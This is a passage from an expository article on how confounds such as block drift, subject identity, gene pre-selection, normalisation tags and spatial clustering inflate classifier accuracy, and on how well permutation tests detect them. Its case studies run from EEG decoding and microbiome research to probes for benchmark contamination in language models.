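The more common remedy is to remove the effect of response time before decoding. When Todd and colleagues did this, their classifier became worse at telling two task rules apart. Woolgar, Golland and Bode, in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, accepted the general point but found that response time made a negligible difference to rule decoding in their data. So the size of the problem has to be measured in each study. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter*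 cites a survey that found only 9% of 170 fMRI studies had modelled response time. Some recent work does check for its effect, including *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition*, where signals related to reward and difficulty remained significant after the researchers removed the part that response time could explain.

### Forty kinds of object in forty blocks

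In 2017, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could use EEG, a recording of electrical activity at the scalp, to identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Six people each viewed 50 pictures of every kind, for half a second per picture. The network was right 83% of the time, compared with 2.5% expected from guessing. Earlier EEG studies had distinguished at most 12 kinds.

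Each person saw all 50 pictures of one kind of object in a single 25-second block. The researchers divided the pictures into training and test sets, so every block contributed to both. EEG signals drift slowly, so each block has its own electrical signature. A network can use that signature to identify the object without detecting any response to the pictures.

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, re-analysed the released recordings. The original network scored 94%, and it still scored 93% when it received only one random millisecond of each recording, so it can't have needed a brain response that unfolds over time. Filtering out the slow frequencies lowered its accuracy to about 30%. Training on five people and testing on the sixth gave chance accuracy, but this alone proves little because EEG patterns differ between people.

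Li and colleagues then made new recordings with two designs. In one, each block again showed a single kind of object, and in the other the kinds were mixed at random. With mixed blocks, all five classifiers scored at chance. They next gave every picture in a mixed block the same arbitrary label, so the labels depended only on the block, not on what the pictures showed. On unfiltered recordings, classifiers predicted these labels almost perfectly.

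The published version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2021), extended the recordings to six people and added a more direct test, in which one participant repeated the single-kind experiment with the kinds in a different order. Classifiers trained on one order and tested on the other scored at chance, although the person and the pictures were the same.

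Spampinato's team had also trained an image-recognition model to reproduce the codes that the network derived from EEG, and presented the result as computer vision guided by the brain. Li and colleagues replaced these codes with random ones that were similar only for images of the same class. The model reproduced the random codes with a mean squared error of 0.55, compared with 0.62 at best in the original study. This suggests that the EEG recordings had contributed nothing beyond the class labels.

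Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, conceded that they had originally analysed unfiltered data and that drift had inflated the 83%. After filtering, their best network scored about 50%, which they consider a real effect. They blame Li's results on analysing each person separately and on recording for more than 23 minutes without reported breaks, during which participants would stop paying attention. They also made their own recordings with mixed blocks. The table compares the two teams' results at the same frequencies (14–70 Hz).

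| Recordings and analysis | One kind per block, true labels | Mixed blocks, arbitrary block labels |
|---|---|---|
| Li's recordings, Li's network, each person separately | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Palazzo's recordings, Li's network, each person separately | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Palazzo's recordings, Li's network, people pooled | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Palazzo's recordings, Palazzo's best network, people pooled | 40.5% | 15.8% |

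The amount of drift clearly varies between recordings, and Palazzo and colleagues have less of it. They put its contribution at no more than 9 points above chance, but that figure comes from two other frequency ranges. In the bottom row of the table it is 13 points if chance is 2.5%. (Their description implies only 20 mixed blocks per person. If each had one label, chance would be 5% and the contribution 11 points.)

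Palazzo and colleagues also tested their networks on recordings from the blank screens between blocks. If the networks relied on drift, they should label a blank screen as the kind of picture shown just before or just after it. They did so 4% to 9% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. This is some evidence against a large effect of drift, but a network trained only on recordings of pictures might fail on blank screens for other reasons.

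The 25-point gap in the bottom row could reflect a response to the pictures or differences between the two kinds of recording, since seeing 50 dogs in a row may put a person in a different state from seeing 50 pianos. When Palazzo and colleagues used the true labels with mixed blocks, their networks scored between 2.1% and 3.0%, which is chance. They argue that mixing the pictures suppresses the brain's response. That may be true, but then no recording that separates the kind of object from the time of viewing supports their decoding claim.

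### What a shuffle would have shown

Li and colleagues used a binomial test, and Palazzo and colleagues compared their accuracies with the nominal chance level. Neither team relied on a permutation test, but the usual one would have misled them. Shuffling the labels of individual pictures scatters each label across all 40 blocks, so the accuracy of a network that recognises blocks falls to about 2.5%. The real score of 83% would be higher than the score from every shuffle, and so would the near-perfect scores on Li's arbitrary labels.

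Shuffling the labels of whole blocks gives the opposite result. Each person saw one block of each kind, so exchanging labels between blocks only renames the kinds, as when the dog block becomes the piano block. A classifier that treats all kinds alike therefore gets the same score on every shuffle as on the real labels, so p = 1. This p-value is correct, as it was for the study with all its patients in one scanner.

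Pooling data from several people allows a more useful shuffle if each person saw the kinds of stimulus in a separately randomised order. The researcher could then redraw each person's order and retrain the network. A network that only recognises blocks would score about as well on the redrawn labels, while one that had found a response shared between people would score worse. Li and colleagues could not establish whether the six participants saw different orders. If all six saw the same order, they would also share effects of time, such as tiredness, and this test would not be justified.

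A better design shows each kind of stimulus in several blocks, in random order, and keeps whole blocks out of the training data. Filtering removes slow changes in voltage, but the strength of fast activity can also change from block to block, so filtering can't replace this design. In Li's recordings, one network still predicted the arbitrary labels well above chance after filtering. Li and colleagues examined 122 recent papers that classify EEG recordings and found similar problems in a significant fraction of them.

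### Running the same analysis on something else

Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, propose a check that could have exposed each of these problems. The researcher keeps the analysis exactly as it is and replaces the brain recordings with something else:

- variables from the experiment's design, such as the trial number
- other measurements, such as response times
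- random numbers

If the analysis "decodes" the condition from the trial number, a brain signal that changes with trial number could produce the published result. The check on design variables and random numbers needs no participants, so researchers can run it before collecting data.

In the EEG case, the researcher would replace each recording with the time at which the picture appeared. A nearest-neighbour classifier would then get almost every picture right, because the nearest pictures in time belong to the same block. For Todd's problem, the researcher would decode the rule from response times alone. If half the people are slower on one rule and half on the other, a t-test on response times finds no difference between the rules, which would falsely reassure the researcher, but the decoder detects the difference within each person. Nolan's test on pure noise is an example of the random-number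 check.

Görgen and colleagues give an example in which a standard precaution backfires. An experiment has four scanner runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. To balance out order effects, A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the brain responds only to the order, with a signal of 10 on the first trial of each run and 20 on the second. A and B both average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference.

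A classifier then trains on three runs and predicts the fourth. If the held-out run has A first, the training data contain one run with A first and two with B first. A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in those runs, so the classifier learns that a high signal means A. In the held-out run the high signal belongs to B, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens in every fold, so the accuracy is 0%. Unlike in the earlier leave-one-out example, the classes stay balanced, but leaving out one run unbalances the order of the conditions.

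The average score in a permutation test that swaps labels within runs would not reveal this fault. Of the 16 possible labellings, six score 0%, eight score 75% and two score 100%, so the average is exactly 50%, the nominal chance level. But ten of the labellings break the counterbalancing and could never have occurred in this experiment. The six that keep it all score 0%, which is the right null distribution for this design. If the observed accuracy were compared with all 16, a real effect would have to overcome the bias before it could look significant. Görgen and colleagues suggest leaving out two runs at a time, one with each order, which brings the accuracy to exactly 50%.

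Their other example uses brain scans from 17 people who pressed a button with the left or right hand, with 12 left presses and three right presses in each run. The researchers averaged each hand's scans within each run and classified the averages. The analysis found information about which hand was used across much of the brain within two seconds of the press, before blood flow could have responded. When they put random numbers through the same steps 10,000 times, the group t-test was significant in 33% of cases. With equal numbers of left and right presses, the rate was 5.4%.

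Right-press averages of three trials vary twice as much as left-press averages of 12, so in the training data the right-press mean tends to lie further from the true common value. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two means, which is on the same side of the true value as the right-press mean, and labels everything beyond it "right". New right-press averages fall beyond the boundary more often than left-press averages do because they vary more, so the accuracy is above 50%.

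A permutation test accounts for this artefact only if the researcher shuffles the labels before averaging the trials. If the researcher shuffles the labels of the finished averages, some averages of three trials swap labels with averages of 12. The shuffled data lose the difference in variability, and the artefact looks like a real effect. If the researcher shuffles the labels of the individual button presses and then averages them again, every shuffle still compares averages of three with averages of 12. The null distribution then includes the artefact, and the test is valid as long as the presses within a run are exchangeable.

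*Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* (2025) applied the check to response times. Its decoder used activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to distinguish blocks in which people judged themselves from blocks in which they judged someone else, and was 63.1% accurate. People responded more slowly when judging themselves, so the researchers sorted the same blocks into fast and slow ones and ran the decoder again. Its accuracy was 51.7%, which did not differ significantly from chance. Sorting by response time separates fast from slow blocks more sharply than sorting by task does, so a decoder that relied on response time should have done at least as well in the second analysis.

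The check covers only the variables the researcher thinks to test. A warning also doesn't prove that the main result is wrong, because a brain area may not respond to a confound that the decoder could in principle use. Görgen and colleagues suggest comparing participants. If the people whose response times are easiest to decode also have the brain activity that is easiest to decode, the confound is probably affecting the result. Finding no such correlation doesn't rule out the confound, and with a dozen or two participants only a strong correlation would be detectable.

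## Cases from medicine, genomics, ecology and language models

### Recognising the person instead of the disease

Phones and wrist sensors record each person many times. If a person's recordings appear in both the training and test data, a classifier can recognise the person instead of the disease, as in the earlier example of people scanned twice. Researchers call this identity confounding.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use four people to illustrate how splitting recordings at random can inflate accuracy. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A classifier that uses walking speed to diagnose someone new will be right about half the time. But if each person contributes ten recordings and the researcher splits the 40 recordings at random,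 the classifier is right every time, because each person walks at a different speed and the classifier can match a test recording to the same person's training recordings.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, used a permutation test to measure this effect. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label, then split the recordings at random and retrained the classifier. A classifier that only recognises people scores just as well on shuffled diagnoses, so in the walking example p = 1.

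The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The centre of the shuffled scores shows how much the classifier gains from recognising people, and the p-value shows whether it has also learned something about the disease.

Some of the data came from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. One analysis used voice recordings from 11 men with the disease and 11 without, matched by age and with at least 100 recordings each. The shuffled scores centred on 0.95 and the real score fell in the middle of them, so the classifier was mostly recognising individual voices, despite its high score. For 22 men who tapped on the screen, the shuffled scores were also well above 0.5, but the real score was in the upper tail of their distribution, which is evidence that tapping carried information about the disease. Two older public collections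 of voice recordings, from 32 and 40 people, also gave shuffled scores well above 0.5.

The shuffled scores fell as the number of participants grew, which Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute to people being harder to tell apart in a larger group. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the largest groups included people with as few as ten recordings, so the classifier also had less data on each person. But Saeb and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 recordings for every person, which supports the explanation.

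The large p-value for the voice data is weak evidence that Parkinson's disease does not affect the voice. When recognising the speakers is enough to score 0.95, information about the disease can add little to the score, and a classifier that can fit its training data by recognising people may never learn a subtler signal. Putting all of a person's recordings on the same side of the train-test split removes the problem. According to Chaibub Neto and colleagues, a review by Saeb's team found that 28 of 62 studies had not done this.

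In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, M. A. Little argues that splitting by person "does not fix" identity confounding. Critics of such splits worry that a classifier trained on a small, varied group of people will underfit, and so score worse than it would with more data. Chaibub Neto and colleagues saw signs of underfitting when they split by person, but they recommend recruiting more people instead of splitting recordings at random. Underfitting can't explain an AUROC of 0.95 on false diagnoses.

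### One diagnosis per person in two cohorts

Alve simulated the effect of treating each window of a recording as an independent case, and also tested two real cohorts. In both cohorts, Alve kept each person in a single fold, averaged the predictions for that person's seven-day windows, and shuffled diagnoses between people.

| | Wrist activity | Smartphone data |
|---|---|---|
| People (with depression) | 55 (23) | 38 (7) |
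| Windows | 788 | 1,938 |
| AUROC | 0.928 | 0.636 |
| Shuffled runs that did as well | 0 of 201 | 9 of 57 |
| p-value | 0.005 | 0.17 |

The label in the smartphone cohort, a class of students, was a score above a cut-off on a depression questionnaire.

The wrist result looks robust to the choices that Alve varied. Five of the 23 patients were in hospital, where the ward routine could change their activity. Without them the AUROC was 0.927 and p was 0.0089. Alve ran only 112 shuffles for this analysis and none matched the real score, so p was at its lowest possible value, 1/113, and the higher p-value doesn't mean that the evidence weakened. Likewise, a version that repeated the choice among eight candidate models in every shuffle gave p = 0.042, the lowest value possible with 23 shuffles.

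Patients also wore the sensor for an average of 17.1 days, compared with 22.7 for healthy people. Matching the groups on recording length lowered the AUROC to 0.890, but Alve had not finished the restricted shuffles needed for a p-value. Other differences, such as medication that affects sleep, could also let a classifier separate the groups, and the test would count them as real associations.

Alve calls the smartphone result a non-rejection rather than an inconclusive test, because 57 shuffles can produce p-values as low as 0.017. There were enough shuffles to reach significance, but too few people to detect a moderate effect reliably. The shuffled scores averaged 0.482 with a standard deviation of 0.150, so significance at the 5% level required an AUROC of about 0.73. If the phone data supported a true AUROC of 0.70, a study of this size would miss the effect more than half the time. The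 95% interval for the real score, 0.39 to 0.86, is consistent with both a useless model and a good one.

The AUROC also depended on how the smartphone cohort was divided into folds. Over six random divisions, the median was 0.712 and the range was 0.194, so the reported 0.636 is on the low side. A score of 0.80 would have been about two standard deviations above the shuffled average, and probably significant.

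### Choosing genes before the shuffle

Studies of gene activity often measure thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples, and researchers usually pick a small set of genes before training a classifier. If they pick the genes using all the samples and then cross-validate, the held-out samples have already influenced the model.

Suppose a researcher has ten tumours and ten normal samples, and measures 2,000 genes that are each high or low at random. Slightly more than half the time, at least one gene will match the diagnosis in 18 or more of the 20 samples. If one gene is high in nine tumours and one normal sample, a classifier that uses only that gene will have 90% accuracy in cross-validation, even though no gene is related to cancer.

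If the researcher keeps the chosen gene and repeats only the cross-validation on shuffled labels, about one shuffle in 900 does as well as the real labels, so p is about 0.001. If the researcher also picks the best of the 2,000 genes again after each shuffle, about 55% of shuffles do as well, so p is about 0.55.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed this selection bias using measurements of 2,000 genes in 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissues. They shuffled the labels 20 times and each time chose genes with a standard method that repeatedly drops the least useful ones. When they chose the genes using all 62 samples, the leave-one-out error averaged close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the choice inside each training set, the error was 40–45%. That is about what guessing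 should give, because randomly calling samples tumours, as often as tumours occur in the data, is wrong 46% of the time.

With the real labels, a different method that selected genes using all the samples gave an error of 6.5% for a three-gene classifier. Repeating the selection in each fold raised the error to about 15% with eight or more genes. So the colon data do contain a signal, but the 6.5% figure exaggerates how well the classifier would work on new tissue.

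A permutation test that repeats the faulty selection in every shuffle is still valid, but it has almost no power in such data. With 128 genes, the error on shuffled labels is near zero, so even a perfect classifier could not do noticeably better. Once the selection is repaired, the error is about 15%, against 40–45% with shuffled labels, a gap that a test on 62 samples would easily detect.

### Normalisation and the cancer microbiome

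Information about the labels can enter the data before a classifier is trained. In 2020 Rob Knight's group at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that 32 of 33 types of cancer had a distinctive signature of microbial DNA, and that most classifiers trained on these signatures were 95% to 100% accurate. The group used 17,625 samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, and normalised the counts to remove differences between sequencing centres.

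Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found that normalisation had given some cancers values that identified them. For example, no adrenal cancer sample contained any DNA from the virus Hepandensovirus. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. This virus was the most important feature in one of the classifiers for adrenal cancer.

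Gihawi and colleagues then selected part of the original table in which every count was zero, covering 12,803 tumours and 66 kinds of microbe. They replaced each zero with its normalised value and ran the original classification code. The classifiers recognised a median of 94% of the samples of their own cancer type and rejected 90% of the others. The team reports no label shuffle, but this experiment didn't need one because the raw counts, all zero, contained no information about cancer type.

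Shuffling the cancer types on the normalised data would not have revealed the fault, because the tags stay with the samples when the labels are shuffled. Shuffling would fail to reveal a copy of the income label among the census features for the same reason.

The original group defended its work with shuffled controls in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They scrambled the labels in one control and the microbial counts in another. Accuracy fell equally for raw and normalised data, which they count as evidence that normalisation had added no bias. They describe repeating the machine-learning assessments, which suggests that they shuffled the data after normalising it. If so, accuracy would have fallen whether or not the data carried tags.

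Shuffling the cancer types before normalisation might not have helped either. Sepich-Poore and colleagues say that the procedure never received the cancer type, and if so, shuffling would leave its output unchanged. The tags could still have come from something related to the cancer type. The blog post *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023) notes that the procedure did receive the type of sample, such as tumour or blood, which was correlated with the hospital. According to the review *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, samples of ten tumour types, including adrenal cancer, all came from one sequencing centre. Correcting for the centre can then add information about the tumour type.

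The blog post also simulates 200 samples in four batches with no disease effect, and normalises them with a procedure that does use the disease label. When the labels were spread at random over the batches, normalisation added no obvious signal. When one fake disease was more common in some batches, the normalised samples clustered by fake disease. An unrestricted shuffle would therefore not reveal the problem, even if the researcher reran the normalisation each time, because it spreads the labels over the batches and removes the imbalance that caused the artefact. Shuffling the labels only within each batch would preserve that imbalance.

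In the stronger part of the defence, Sepich-Poore and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the samples from each of seven sequencing centres, and raw and normalised data gave the same AUROC. Differences between centres can't explain that result, but each centre received samples from several hospitals, and differences between those could.

The comparison also doesn't settle the other objection, that most of the supposed microbial DNA was human. The original analysis found an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* DNA in bladder cancer samples, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36. Sepich-Poore and colleagues attribute such differences to a newer reference genome and estimate that only about 1% of the genomes in their original databases contained human sequences.

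*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors (*All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer*, Retraction Watch, 2024). Researchers still dispute the underlying claim. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* compared two processing pipelines. For 19 or 20 of 24 cancer types, depending on the direction of the comparison, a cancer's profile in one pipeline was significantly closer to its own profile in the other than to those of other cancers. This is evidence against an artefact of one pipeline. But both pipelines started from the same archive, so contamination that differed between hospitals could produce the same agreement.

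### Neighbouring sites in ecology

Ecologists face a similar problem when they predict where a species lives. Nearby sites tend to have similar soil and climate, and species often spread from one site to the next. Shuffling individual sites removes both patterns, so the null distribution is too narrow.

Suppose an ecologist surveys 200 forest plots in 20 clusters of ten, and tests whether a moss grows better on acid soil when in fact the two are unrelated. If a is the correlation between two plots of a cluster in acidity, b is the same correlation for moss cover, m is the number of plots per cluster and n is the total, the correlation between acidity and moss cover has a variance of about

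(1 + (m − 1)ab) / n

If a and b are both 0.8, the standard deviation of the correlation is 0.18. Shuffling the plots one by one gives correlations with a standard deviation of only 0.07, so a two-sided test at the 5% level would find a relationship about 45% of the time when none exists. Surveying more plots in the same clusters raises this false positive rate, because m grows.

Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem if the ecologist holds out plots at random, because most of those plots have neighbours in the training set. A flexible model can recognise the cluster from its soil and predict whatever grew in the neighbouring plots. The clusters play the same role as the people in the smartphone studies. The ecologist should hold out whole clusters, and shuffle whole clusters if they are far enough apart to be exchangeable.

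Many landscapes have no such clusters, because the similarity between sites fades gradually with distance. One option is to slide the whole map of species records across the map of soils, which keeps the spatial pattern within each map. As with the time shifts used for brain recordings, wrapping the map around its edges creates artificial seams, and the method assumes that the statistical patterns are the same everywhere. A mountain range that affects both soil and species would violate that assumption.

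### Probing a language model for memorised test questions

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal states of a larger model. Researchers use probes to find out what information each layer of a language model represents. One proposed use is detecting benchmark contamination, which happens when a model's training text included the questions later used to test it. The researcher trains a probe to tell suspect questions apart from a reference set that the model has not seen.

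Label shuffling alone can't show that the model remembers the suspect questions, because the two sets may also differ in topic, wording or date. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of WikiMIA, a standard dataset for this task that separates Wikipedia text by date. A classifier that used only the text, not the tested model, told its two sets apart with about 86% accuracy.

An obvious correction is to train a second classifier on such nuisance features, subtract its accuracy from the probe's, and recompute the difference for every shuffle. Braun tested this on simulated data in which the sets differed on the surface but the model remembered neither. At the 5% level, the false-positive rate depended on how many features the nuisance classifier used:

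| Nuisance features | Accuracy of the nuisance classifier | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65% | 3% |
| 400 | 61% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 99% |

With more features and the same number of questions, the nuisance classifier learns less well, so the researcher subtracts too little. In the shuffled runs, neither classifier learns anything and the difference between them stays near zero, so the surface difference left over in the real run looks significant.

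Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. If Aₗ is its accuracy at layer l, C is the accuracy of the nuisance classifier and the weights wₗ add up to zero, then

Σ wₗ (Aₗ − C) = Σ wₗ Aₗ

so C drops out. This assumes that surface differences are equally easy to detect at every layer. When Braun made them grow by half with depth in one simulation, the false-positive rate was 72%. To remove the assumption, Braun splits unseen reference questions into two groups that differ on the surface, measures how well a probe separates them at each layer, and subtracts this placebo profile. The false-positive rate fell to 5% in that simulation.

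The shuffling itself takes little compute because the probe is a ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels. Braun computes the matrix once and then runs 2,000 shuffles in 2.4 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for retraining the probe on every shuffle. The shortcut works only if the matrix does not depend on the labels. But Braun describes tuning the regularisation strength on part of the training data. This tuning normally uses the labels, so a strict test would repeat it for every shuffle.

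Braun then applied the test to models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated by adding randomly chosen benchmark questions to their training text. The remaining questions from the benchmark served as the reference set, so the two sets were exchangeable by design. One of four tests gave p = 0.0075, for the model trained on the questions seven times. The result for the model trained on them 50 times was not significant.

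The significance came entirely from the placebo correction. Subtracting the same number from the real and shuffled scores would leave p unchanged, so the correction must have applied only to the real score. The correction also varied with how Braun split the reference questions. Over eight random splits, its standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores. When Braun added this variation to the null distribution, p rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

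Braun reports no contamination in any of the four tests, but the contamination was real, so all four are missed detections. In the simulations, the test needed accuracy to rise by about one to two points across the layers to detect an effect 80% of the time. Memorised questions may leave a weaker trace than that, or no trace in the states that the probe reads.

### Tests that allow for a confound

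In several of these cases the researcher knows of a confound and wants to know whether the model has learned anything else. If the confound has only a few categories, as sequencing centre does, the researcher can test this with a restricted permutation within each category. Chaibub Neto and colleagues mention another of their permutation methods, which measures how much demographic confounds such as age and sex contribute to a classifier's performance.

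When a confound is continuous, such as exact age, almost no two people share the same value, so there is almost nobody to swap labels with. One solution is to allow every swap but make plausible ones more likely. Suppose a disease affects 60% of 70-year-olds and 20% of 40-year-olds in the study population. The sample contains one patient aged 70 and one healthy person aged 40. The actual labelling has a relative probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the swapped one 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The shuffle should produce the swapped labelling one time in seven instead of half the time. Across a whole sample, the age gap between patients and healthy people is then about the same under shuffled labels as under real ones, so a model that has learned only age does about as well on both.

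Tamas Spisak's 2022 confounder tests apply this idea to a model's predictions without retraining the model. The full confounder test checks whether the predictions are related to the label after accounting for the confound, so a small p-value suggests that the model has learned more than the confound. The partial confounder test checks whether the predictions are related to the confound among people with the same label, so a small p-value is evidence of bias. A large p-value in the partial test doesn't show that the model is unbiased, since the sample may be too small to detect the bias.

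These tests depend on correctly describing how the confound relates to the label. In the example, the analyst has to estimate the 60% and the 20%, usually by fitting a curve to the same data. If the disease is most common in middle age and the curve assumes a steady rise with age, the shuffled labels will have the wrong age pattern. A larger sample won't help if the shape of the curve is wrong, because the null distribution narrows while the error stays the same size.

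The confound also has to be measured accurately. If scans reflect how much people actually smoke but the researcher adjusts for how much they say they smoke, part of the effect of smoking remains and can look like a sign of disease. If nobody recorded the confound, its whole effect remains.

Tests that don't refit the model are best suited to predictions for a separate test set. With cross-validated predictions, it is safer to redraw the labels by the same weighted rule and rerun the whole pipeline each time, although this takes far more computation. Even that can't help if every patient is older than every healthy person, or if all the patients come from one scanner.

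## How published studies use and report the test

Five studies from late 2025 and 2026 each use the test differently. In *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) recorded the magnetic fields of one man's brain while he imagined saying the digits 0 to 9, and trained a small neural network to identify the digit. In *Dual-format attentional template during preparation in human visual cortex*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) decoded from brain scans which of two tilted patterns a person was preparing to look for. In *Reconstruction of Imagined Melody with Relative Pitch Decoding in Electrocorticography*, an unrelated team, Kwon, Shin and colleagues (2026), used electrodes on the brains of ten epilepsy patients to decode the notes of songs the patients imagined.

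In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) used brain scans made while people learned a task to predict who would later act out of habit. In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) proposed label shuffling as a general check on whether to trust a biomedical classifier, and tried it on several bacterial datasets.

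| Task | Labels the researchers shuffled | Number of shuffles | Steps they reran | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined digits | 1,000 test trials | 100,000 | Scoring only | 22.6% against 10%, p = 1/100,001 |
| Attended tilt | Training trials | 1,000 per person | Training | Above chance in four brain areas, p < 0.004 |
| Imagined melody | Single notes | 200 per patient | Training, validation and testing | 26.7% against 16.7%, p < 0.01 across patients |
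| Habit | People | 5,000 | The search for a predictive brain area | AUROC 0.67 in new people, p = 0.044 |
| Bacteria | Whole strains | Up to 6,435 | Training | p from 0.001 to 1 |

Luck can't explain the 22.6% accuracy on digits. Guessing among ten digits on 1,000 trials would give 10% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, so the result is 13 standard deviations above chance. The p-value of 1/100,001 is the smallest possible with 100,000 shuffles. Shuffling single trials is sound here because the digits appeared in pseudorandom order and all the test trials came from a separate run.

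But the digit stayed on the screen the whole time the man imagined saying it, so a network that read the digit's shape from his visual system would pass the same test. The network relied most on activity about 242 milliseconds after the digit appeared, with smaller peaks near 100 and 170 milliseconds, which the MegNIST team link to vision and the recognition of written words. To separate imagined speech from vision, a researcher could show the digit first and have the man imagine saying it later, in front of a blank screen.

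The melody study has a similar gap. All eight sessions used the same five songs, so a note's place in the song partly predicts which note it is, and a classifier could guess notes from any brain activity that changes over the four seconds of imagining. Shuffling single notes destroys the link between place and note. The team found that accuracy hardly changed when they dropped the first two notes of each trial, and that the same features did not predict absolute pitch. The second check is weaker than it looks because the songs came in three keys, so place predicts the relative note (Do, Re, Mi) much better than the absolute pitch. Swapping whole eight-note sequences of labels between trials would keep the link between place and note in the null distribution.

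The melody study's chance level also needs careful interpretation. Re makes up about 30% of the test notes, so a classifier that always answered "Re" would beat the study's average accuracy of 26.7%. But because the team balanced the six notes in training, a classifier that learned nothing should average 16.7%. The average of the six per-note accuracies would have been a clearer score.

Chen and colleagues shuffled only the training labels, which is unjustified under cross-validation, as discussed earlier. They cross-validated when decoding the attended tilt from scans of the same task. But for their main finding, they trained on scans of people viewing a single pattern and tested on separate scans of people waiting for one, so the scheme is defensible there. That classifier succeeded in visual areas only when a bright flash interrupted the wait, and they conclude that the brain holds a hidden,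 picture-like template of what it expects to see.

Johri and colleagues handled the search for a brain area well. In each of 5,000 shuffles they recomputed the whole map of accuracies and kept the strongest cluster, so the null distribution accounts for the search. They found a patch of the left posterior putamen, but gave no p-value for its overall score in the 108 people they had used to find it. They then applied the decoder unchanged to 36 new healthy people (p = 0.044) and 55 psychiatric patients (AUROC 0.74, p = 0.001).

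### Does a small p-value mean that a signal will generalise?

Wadduwage and colleagues write that a p-value below 0.05 means the model's performance "reflects a generalizable signal". Their own experiments are a good test of this claim.

One study uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and labels each image by whether its digit is in 0–4 or 5–9. The ten digits stand in for ten patients or bacterial strains, each with thousands of images. A network sorted the images with 98.5% accuracy, although the digits in each group share no feature that separates them from the other group. It had learned to recognise each digit and remember its group, which it could do for any of the 252 ways of splitting ten digits into two fives, so p was 0.91. The test usefully exposed a high accuracy that would not carry over to a new strain.

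The researchers then rotated the digits 0–4 by 10 degrees. Accuracy rose to 99.7% and p fell to 0.008. In a similar experiment with pictures of clothing, they tinted one group red. With a moderate tint, accuracy was 99.2% and p was 0.012.

In these experiments, the rotation and the tint are the signal the network is supposed to find. In a laboratory, they could just as well come from a tilted camera or a different lamp, a confound like the scanner in earlier examples. The p-value would be just as small, so it doesn't support the word "generalizable". Wadduwage and colleagues describe the labels as treatments that a researcher assigns, but nobody randomly assigned antibiotic resistance to these strains.

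The accuracy would not generalise either. A classifier could get most of the 99.7% by recognising digits, without the rotation. To find out how a classifier does on new strains, a researcher has to hold out whole strains, regardless of the p-value.

Large p-values need the same caution. For resistant and susceptible *Staphylococcus aureus*, the dataset had five strains, two of one kind and three of the other. That allows ten labellings, so p could not fall below 0.1 even for a perfect classifier. Three models scored between 70% and 80%, with p from 0.8 to 1. Wadduwage and colleagues read this as agreement that the measurements carry no sign of resistance. The p-values do show that these scores are no evidence of resistance, since the models did as well on most arbitrary groupings of the five strains. But the test could not have detected a sign of resistance at the usual 0.05 threshold, even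 if there was one.

### Comparing two models

Many papers test whether one model beats another, which is different from testing whether a model beats chance. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, distinguishes tests of the difference between two algorithms from permutation tests of a complete pipeline. Shuffling the labels doesn't show whether one model beats another, because it reduces both to chance performance, whereas two equally good models may both be excellent.

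The usual permutation test for comparing two models swaps their scores and leaves the labels unchanged. Suppose models A and B go through the same ten-fold cross-validation, and each fold gives a difference, A's score minus B's. The argument is that if the models are equally good, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign, so the researcher flips the signs at random, as in the one-sample tests on brain scans. Ten folds have 1,024 possible patterns of signs, so if A scores higher on every fold, the two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

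Flipping the sign of each difference separately would be valid if the ten differences were independent. But any one sample suits one of the models slightly better, so the differences lean the same way, and separate flips remove this correlation. If every pair of differences has correlation r, the variance of their average is about 1 + 9r times its variance under sign-flipping. With r = 0.1, a test at the 5% level would find a difference between equally good models about 15% of the time.

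The only swap that preserves the dependence between folds exchanges the models' names in all ten folds at once. That leaves two arrangements, so p could never be below 0.5.

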